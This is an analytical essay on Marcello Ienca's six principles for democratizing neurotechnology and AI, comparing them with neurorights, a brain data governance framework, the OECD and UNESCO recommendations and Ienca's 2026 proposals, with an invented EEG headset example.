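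Ienca also discusses a proposal by Dirk Helbing and colleagues to make leading scientific institutions trustees of data and algorithms that escape democratic control. This could help where the details are too technical or too private to publish. It would also give a few institutions a great deal of power, which is hard to reconcile with his first principle.

### Inclusiveness

Ienca wants no group to be left behind as cognitive technology spreads. He cites a 2012 study, co-authored by an FBI technologist, which found that commercial face recognition algorithms did 5 to 10% worse on African Americans than on white people. He recommends more diverse training data and algorithms that explain their decisions so that people can find hidden biases.

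Later tests also found large gaps. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that classify faces by gender. IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Ienca cites Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League as a good example, and he holds up IBM and Microsoft as models for other principles.

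In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. Many wrongly judged photographs of two different people to show the same person 10 to 100 times as often for African American and Asian faces as for white ones. Some of the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps. Developers have improved their products since then, so the figures don't describe products on sale in 2026. The 2012 study measured something different, so comparing the two can't show whether the problem grew or shrank.

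NIST found these gaps by running the algorithms on large numbers of photographs and comparing the errors, without any explanation from the algorithms. Ienca calls self-explaining algorithms "the best way" to find hidden bias, but outside testing works even when a company keeps its design secret. Accuracy is also only part of fairness, since a minority that police already watch too closely may not want a system that recognises its members more reliably.

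Ienca's other example appears to be a mistake. He credits OpenAI with a plan to adapt software modules to local languages and currencies, citing an "Open AI" software specification. His footnote leads to SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source projects. The specification probably belongs to an older, unrelated toolkit with the same name, so it is not evidence of the company's plans.

### User-centeredness

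Under this principle, developers should follow users' needs and choices, and involve users as equals in design, development and implementation. Ienca fears that people will otherwise become passive buyers of whatever companies sell. He also expects users to adopt technology more readily when it suits them. He is especially concerned about people with dementia and other vulnerable patients.

His main example is a 2014 article by Andrea Kübler and colleagues on BCIs for people with severe paralysis. Engineers had usually judged a BCI by its accuracy and speed. Kübler and colleagues also measured the effort it took and users' satisfaction, and planned for developers to revise the device based on the results. In four studies, 19 people with severe motor impairments tried programs for communication and entertainment. Even people who were almost completely paralysed could take part in the evaluation.

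This kind of evaluation is still useful, as the home ratings by Card and colleagues' participant show. But people who rate a device have much less say than people who design it as equals, because the researchers choose the questions and the company can ignore the answers.

Users also have needs that become apparent only after a device has been designed. Second Sight, a US company, stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, when more than 350 blind people had received them. Users who had helped to design the implant would still have had no way to keep the company in business. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) calls for lifelong continuity of care for people with neural prostheses, which would probably help them more than taking part in design.

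### Convergence

In the narrow sense, convergence means interoperability, the ability of cognitive technology's components to exchange data and work together. Ienca warns that too much interoperability could make data less secure. In the broad sense, convergence means merging neurotechnology with AI. He hopes that this merger will eventually empower individuals and give them "ultimate control and protection against malevolent applications", but doesn't explain how.

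The technology has developed much as he expected. In his example of shared control, a person uses a BCI to tell a robot to turn left, and the robot's own sensors keep it from hitting the furniture. Modern speech implants similarly divide the work between person and machine. Of the companies he lists, Facebook abandoned its plan for a head-mounted BCI in 2021 in favour of a wristband that reads muscle signals, and Neuralink put its first implant in a person in January 2024.

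The hope of protection looks weaker in light of *Governing neuro-AI*, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's statement of 8 September 2026. In it, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) advises the European Commission on what it calls neuro-AI infrastructures, which include the devices, models, cloud services and business practices through which organisations collect brain data and reuse it to build AI products. Such systems could infer a person's mental state, adapt to it, influence the person and measure the result, in a continuous loop. The EGE considers this a different problem from protecting individuals' data, because the infrastructure involves political and economic choices as well as technical ones. It also notes that many of the capabilities are still unevenly developed.

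Shenderuk-Zhidkov (2026) raises a related worry about language models that turn neural data into meaning. These models can help people communicate and learn, but can also erode their agency. If a model regularly supplies the words, the user may gradually adopt its patterns of expression.

The EGE doesn't want to halt convergence. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises its recommendations, which include legal protection for brain data and for whatever companies infer from it, public-interest capacity to govern the infrastructure, and responsible development of AI models trained on brain data. The medical case for such work is strong. Viktor Jirsa, a neuroscientist in Marseille, wants doctors to be able to test treatments on a computer model of a patient's brain, according to Horizon Magazine's *The AI revolution reaching inside the brain*.

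A loop that reads and influences the brain could protect its user if the user controlled it, for example by detecting an attack on an implant. A company that controlled the same loop could use it to keep the user looking at advertisements. Merging the technologies doesn't determine who controls the result, so convergence in the broad sense is an engineering direction with no democratic value of its own.

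### An illustration: a headset that decodes in the cloud

Suppose a company sells an EEG headset that scores its wearer's concentration. The headset sends each recording to the company's servers, where an AI model decodes it and returns the score. The company and the figures below are invented to show how the six principles work together.

To avoid centralized control, the company should decode recordings on the wearer's phone. With a central server, one business holds every wearer's brain data, and a government could demand all of it with a single order. But the company has a strong reason to prefer a central server. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that brain data is becoming a valuable resource for product development and personalisation.

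Inclusiveness, however, is a reason for the company to collect some recordings. EEG electrodes often make poor contact through thick, curly hair. If 2% of wearers have such hair and the model gets their concentration wrong 30% of the time, against 8% for everyone else, the overall error rate is 8.4%, which looks fine. To find the problem, the company needs recordings from these wearers and some information about their hair. If every recording stays on a phone, the company may never notice. It could pay volunteers to share their data, but it would have to recruit them carefully, since the people most likely to volunteer may not be the ones the headset fails.

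Openness and transparency are easier to satisfy, as long as the company decides separately what to publish for each layer. It can publish the circuit design, the file format and test results for different groups of wearers, but it shouldn't publish the recordings. Publishing the model's weights would let outsiders check the company's claims, but it would also let an employer run the model on staff recordings without the company's knowledge.

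Interoperability has a similar drawback. An open file format lets wearers take their old recordings to a competitor, which makes them less dependent on the company. Panellists at the brain commons summit criticised makers of other wearables for closed formats that keep users from their raw data. But an open format would also make it easier for an insurer to combine brain recordings with medical and shopping records. If the company connected the headset to an AI assistant that changed what it showed whenever the wearer's attention drifted, it would have built a simple version of the loop that worries the EGE.

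Whether user-centeredness can settle some of these conflicts depends on who counts as the user. A student who buys the headset may accept cloud decoding in exchange for longer battery life. A lorry driver whose employer buys it may want an off switch, which the employer would regard as a defect. Ienca's principles don't establish whose wishes come first, and he doesn't rank the principles.

A reasonable design would decode on the phone, use an open format, leave the recordings with the wearer and train the model on data from paid volunteers. It would probably cost more and improve more slowly than the cloud version. Under Ienca's principles, the company would most likely decide whether that is worth it.

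### Which principles give people a say

Most of the six principles concern access. Openness gives people designs and research results, inclusiveness makes the technology work for more people, and interoperability lets them move between products. Avoiding centralized control lets small developers enter the field and limits what powerful organisations can do, but it doesn't give the public a vote. Transparency gives people information they need to take part in decisions, but no right to do so.

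User-centeredness is the only principle that gives anyone a direct say, and it gives that say to users, mainly over design. The driver might count as a user, but a citizen who thinks employers shouldn't be allowed to buy such headsets at all would not. Ienca defines democratization as group decision-making, but none of his principles creates a body in which the public makes decisions.

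## How the principles compare with Ienca's later governance proposals

Ienca had already helped to write a list of rights, but the six principles do not include one. In April 2017, just over a year before the democratization paper appeared, he and the bioethicist Roberto Andorno proposed four "neurorights", or human rights that protect the brain and mind. Cognitive liberty is the freedom to control one's own mind, including the freedom to refuse a brain device. Mental privacy protects people from anyone obtaining information about their minds without consent. Mental integrity protects them from harmful interference with the brain, and psychological continuity protects their identity from changes that others impose.

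Ienca doesn't cite that article in the democratization paper. He cites a *Nature* article from later in 2017 in which Rafael Yuste, Sara Goering and colleagues also called for neurorights, but he uses it only as a source on problems such as algorithmic bias. He comes close to cognitive liberty under user-centeredness, where he says that people should have more control over their own cognitive processing. But this is advice to developers, whereas a right would give a person a claim against a developer, an employer or the state. A right would also cover people who aren't users, whom Ienca's definition of democratization leaves out, such as a suspect whom the police question with a brain scanner.

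### Neurorights

Ienca (2021), in *On Neurorights*, traced these rights back to three older ones: freedom of thought, privacy and mental integrity. Which of them covers a given case matters because the UN Human Rights Committee allows no limits on freedom of thought, whereas a state may limit privacy for a good enough reason. A government could try to justify a compulsory brain scan as a way to catch terrorists if the scan only breached privacy, but no justification would be acceptable if it breached freedom of thought.

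Ienca thought that press coverage of neurorights was crucial for democratic participation in the debate, but he worried that academic work had not kept up and that competing lists of rights would cause confusion. By then Yuste's advocacy had influenced lawmakers in Chile, which amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Radu (2025) reports in *Cognitive frontiers* that the Council of Europe and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee separately concluded that it would be better to adapt existing rights than to create new ones. Ienca and Andorno had allowed for either approach in 2017.

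### AI guidelines and the call for a pause

In 2019 Ienca, Anna Jobin and Effy Vayena published *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, a review of 84 documents from governments, companies and other organisations. No principle appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Ienca's six principles include transparency and inclusiveness, which overlaps with justice, but not privacy. They also include decentralised control, which is not among the eleven principles the review identified.

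Much of the agreement was only in wording. Organisations that endorsed transparency disagreed about what developers should disclose, with proposals ranging from source code to the fact that they were using AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found similar disagreements about what the other principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. Ienca's six principles have the same problem because he drew them from common positions.

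Ienca's April 2023 comment, *Don't pause giant AI for the wrong reasons*, discusses the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. A moratorium was at the strict end of the range of policies he had considered in 2018. The comment cites the guidelines review and a report by Kenneth Oye on the "proactive and adaptive governance" of synthetic biology, but not the democratization paper.

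### A framework for brain data

Ienca's most detailed later proposal is *Towards a Governance Framework for Brain Data* (Ienca, Fins and colleagues, 2021). Its twenty authors, who include Andorno, Yuste and Vayena, developed it from a workshop in Switzerland in November 2019. They define brain data as quantitative data about the structure, activity and function of the human brain.

Ienca and colleagues think brain data need special care because people can't easily hold back a brain signal the way they can a remark, and because a recording that reveals little today may reveal more when decoding improves. Existing law also has gaps. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymised data, yet someone may later be able to identify the person behind an "anonymous" recording. Data from a consumer headset may not count as health data. They therefore propose action in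 four areas: binding regulation, ethics and soft law, responsible innovation, and human rights.

Binding regulation would make brain data a special category of personal data, as genetic data already are under the GDPR. Protection would begin when a company collects a recording, even if nobody has analysed it or linked it to a person. Health insurers would need the user's explicit written consent to look for signs of neurological illness in headset data. Labour law could stop employers from using brain data to monitor productivity or to dismiss people. Ienca and his co-authors also want legal guidelines to protect soldiers from misuse of their brain data in war and peace. The six principles include no comparable protection for soldiers, even though military use was one of Ienca's main worries in 2018.

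Soft law would reach companies that research ethics committees don't supervise. Before collecting identifiable brain data, a company would have to check that it couldn't get the same result by less intrusive means, without brain data. It would also need explicit consent for a specific use, and clicking to accept the terms of service would not be enough. The company would have to tell people what it decodes and how accurately, how long it keeps the recordings, who can see them, and who is liable for a leak. People would have to opt in before anyone shared their data or combined it with other information, such as a social media profile.

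Responsible innovation concerns engineering and business practice. Developers would agree on technical standards, test their products properly, watch for problems after release and stop making unsupported claims about mental wellbeing. They could also record fewer EEG channels and use methods that protect privacy. With differential privacy, for example, a company adds random noise to the statistics it publishes, so that readers can learn about a group but very little about any one member. With federated learning, each device trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes. A headset maker could then learn from recordings on its customers' phones without copying the recordings to a central server.

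The proposals on human rights are the least settled. They leave open whether states should add clauses to treaties or adopt a new declaration, and whether neurorights are new rights or new interpretations of old ones. The proposal on business is firmer. Outside medicine, a company should not process brain data for its own "legitimate interest" when this conflicts with a person's fundamental rights.

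The framework cites the *Neuron* paper on dual use and the 2017 article on neurorights, but not the democratization paper, so there is no evidence that the six principles shaped it. The framework protects individuals better than the principles do, but it does less to address concentrated power. For example, a company could obtain valid consent from ten million people, encrypt every recording and still dominate the market.

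### The OECD and UNESCO Recommendations

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first international standard for neurotechnology on 11 December 2019, ten days after Ienca's paper appeared in a journal issue. The timing is a coincidence, since the project behind the standard began in 2015. A steering group of national delegates and appointed experts guided the drafting. Ienca's biography on the European Law Blog, which published Malgieri and Ienca (2021), lists the steering group among the bodies he was then serving as a member or adviser. It doesn't give the date he joined, so it isn't evidence that he helped draft the standard.

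The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* (2019) is soft law with nine principles. On inclusion, the OECD wants neurotechnology to be available to those in need and wants underrepresented groups to take part in research and development. It supports "open science", including shared infrastructure for storing and auditing data. It also asks organisations to protect cognitive liberty, which it defines as "the right to mental self-determination", and to prevent discrimination based on brain data in employment and insurance.

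The OECD Recommendation also addresses two weaknesses in Ienca's account of democratization. It defines stakeholders as everyone involved in neurotechnology or affected by it, including a lorry driver whose employer buys a headset and a suspect in a scanner. One of its nine principles is public deliberation, which none of Ienca's six provides. Under this principle, organisations should hold dialogues with varied participants and take the results into account "wherever possible", but this is still consultation because nobody has to follow the participants' recommendations. The Recommendation's stated purpose is limited to neurotechnology for health. According to Radu, 39 countries had adhered to it by late 2025. The OECD published its *Neurotechnology Toolkit* in 2024 to help policymakers carry it out.

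UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a broader Recommendation, also non-binding, on 11 November 2025. Ienca's role is clearer this time because TUM's *Setting the boundaries* (2025) identifies him as a member of the Ad Hoc Expert Group that UNESCO set up for the work. Hervé Chneiweiss, another author of the brain data framework, led the group with Nita Farahany. The Recommendation was a joint effort, and governments had the final say, so Ienca's membership doesn't show that any particular provision was his.

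According to TUM, UNESCO asks governments to keep neurotechnology inclusive and affordable. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* adds that national rules should protect mental privacy, ensure fair access to therapies, and prevent misuse by employers and businesses. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, notes that in paragraph 17 UNESCO applies its ethical principles to any data that allow inferences about mental states, whether or not the data come from the brain. Under paragraphs 85 and 86, states should consider treating all such data as sensitive. The same paragraphs cover companies that require people to hand over data to use a service, and advertisers who target people without their informed consent.

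The table shows what became of the six principles in the brain data framework and the UNESCO text.

| Principle in the 2018 paper | Brain data framework | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance of centralized control | Absent, though federated learning would keep recordings dispersed | Absent from the paragraphs that Horiuchi analyses |
| Openness | Changed: data sharing for research, with no call for open designs | Open designs absent from the paragraphs that Horiuchi analyses |
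| Transparency | Changed: companies tell each person what they decode and who can see it | Changed: informed consent to uses such as targeted advertising |
| Inclusiveness | Kept, with added protection against discrimination based on brain data | Kept: affordable technology and fair access to therapies |
| User-centeredness | Changed: control over one's data replaces an equal part in design | Changed: control over one's own mind and data |
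| Convergence | Changed: people must opt in before anyone combines brain data with other data | Changed: the same ethical principles for brain data and other data about the mind |

Decentralisation and open designs are less prominent in the brain data framework than in the 2019 principles, while data protection and rights are more prominent. The evidence for a similar change in the UNESCO text is weaker, because Horiuchi concentrates on inferences about the mind and other paragraphs may deal with open technology. The change does not prove that Ienca changed his mind, since a text that needs the agreement of twenty authors or 194 states may leave out things that one contributor still believes. The subject had also narrowed from whole technologies to the data they produce, and publishing a headset's design does little to protect its wearer's recordings.

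### Ienca's proposals in 2026

Ienca's own recent views are easier to see in a presentation he gave alone, at a public hearing of the German Ethics Council on 19 March 2026. His slides, *Nicht-medizinische Neurotechnologien* (Ienca, 2026), set out five priorities for neurotechnology, with particular attention to uses outside medicine.

The first proposal is that the rules should depend on context and be stricter outside medicine. Outside medicine, applications that record or infer mental states would be restricted by default. An organisation could use one only if it had a legitimate and demonstrable need, no less intrusive alternative existed, and independent assessors had examined the effects on human rights and data protection. Suppose a haulage company wants its drivers to wear headsets that detect fatigue. Preventing crashes is a legitimate need, but the company would probably fail the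 second condition if shorter shifts would prevent as many crashes.

This is closer to strict regulation than the middle course Ienca took in 2018. His earlier objection, that strict rules could deprive society of the technology's benefits, is weaker here because medical uses would have separate criteria. The proposal is also proactive in the earlier paper's sense, because the company would have to justify the headsets before the drivers put them on.

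Ienca later returns to two of his earlier principles, transparency and user-centeredness, in a more practical form. On transparency, he cites a review he conducted with two colleagues, which found that only 14 of 161 AI-based approaches in neurotechnology used methods that make the AI's output explainable. He lists limited hardware and energy among the reasons, a constraint for implants that run on small batteries. On user-centeredness, he describes 106 interviews with patients in Germany, Switzerland and Canada who use brain stimulation or BCIs for movement. Researchers asked how the devices affected the patients' sense of agency, body and identity.

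The other two priorities are to make neurotechnology more secure and to protect people from false hopes. One of his cases is a 66-year-old woman with a degenerative brain disease, whose deep brain stimulation surgery in 2019 had little effect. In despair, she attempted suicide. Nobody had misused the technology, so a policy aimed only at hostile governments and criminals would not have helped her.

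None of the five priorities concerns decentralised control or public decision-making. A workshop that Ienca's university hosted in July 2026 also largely left these subjects out. The International Brain Initiative's *Operationalizing Responsible AI Processing of Brain Data* describes the three-day meeting but does not name Ienca. Specialists in neuroscience, AI, ethics, law and data governance met to turn general principles into instructions for researchers, doctors, companies and regulators. They used a modified Delphi method, in which experts give their views over several rounds and revise them after seeing each other's answers.

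A TUM team then began writing up the results as a toolkit and was due to send a draft to the International Brain Initiative's neuroethics working group in September. The initiative wants the toolkit to reflect different cultures and legal systems, and a lecture before the workshop dealt with community participation. But the listed participants are the initiative's own members and experts. Specialists are well placed to decide how to encrypt a brain recording, but whether an employer should be able to demand one is a political question that, on Ienca's definition of democratization, other people should help answer.

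### Should the rules single out brain data?

Horiuchi argues against rules that cover only brain data, using the example of an employer who receives a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. The score might come from a headband that records brain signals or from software that has read the applicant's writing and old social media posts, and the applicant may lose the job either way. California's legal definition of neural data, however, excludes information inferred from other sources, so an employer could avoid a rule about neural data by using the software instead of the headband.

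The software can do harm even when it is inaccurate. Horiuchi cites a study in which language models estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own answers to a questionnaire, so they accounted for only about 8% of the variation. An employer who trusted such a score would often reject the wrong person. Horiuchi also opposes a broad legal category of "mental data" because it could make such a poor guess look like a fact about somebody's mind.

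In The Transmitter, José Muñoz of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues for use-based laws, starting from a Chilean lawsuit in which he had contributed to a brief for the plaintiff, former senator Guido Girardi. Girardi had bought an EEG headset from the US company Emotiv and chosen the free licence. He could not get his own recordings without paying for a "Pro" licence, but Emotiv could keep them after he deleted his account and share them for purposes he had never specifically approved. In 2023, Radu reports, Chile's Supreme Court found that Emotiv had failed to protect his brain data and ordered the company to delete it. Emotiv's terms would also be objectionable for a sleep tracker that never measured the brain.

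Ienca can accept most of this objection, and he partly anticipated it. In 2018 he defined cognitive technology by its effect on thinking, regardless of the hardware. In *On Neurorights* he wrote that mental privacy should cover information inferred from behaviour as well as from brain recordings. In his slides for the German Ethics Council, he goes further and criticises the GDPR and Chilean law for focusing on raw data, which he thinks burdens legitimate research and leaves non-medical products too lightly regulated. He wants regulators to consider how and why an organisation processes data, and to base the rules on the inferences it draws.

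That criticism also applies to the brain data framework he helped to write, which called for special protection for brain data from the moment of collection. The reasons for this still hold, though. If a recording may reveal more in ten years than it does today, a law that covers only present uses protects it too late. Rules based on the source of the data are also easier to enforce, since an inspector can see whether a headset has electrodes but can't easily see what a company infers on its servers. And an implant can injure or manipulate its user in ways that reading someone's posts can't.

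These arguments support modest protection for all brain recordings, such as consent, security and a right to deletion, with the strictest limits reserved for harmful inferences from any source. Horiuchi similarly proposes the same basic test for every source, plus extra duties for devices that are invasive or act directly on the brain.

Rules based on inference would bring AI and neurotechnology back under one policy, as Ienca wanted in 2018, but they could easily cover too much. A chatbot that softens its tone when a user seems upset is arguably inferring a mental state outside medicine, and Ienca's three conditions would be a heavy burden for such a small adjustment. Horiuchi would sort permitted uses into three tiers, with basic duties at the bottom and independent checks at the top for high-stakes uses such as hiring. That is more workable, although Horiuchi acknowledges that the boundaries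 between tiers are provisional and untested.
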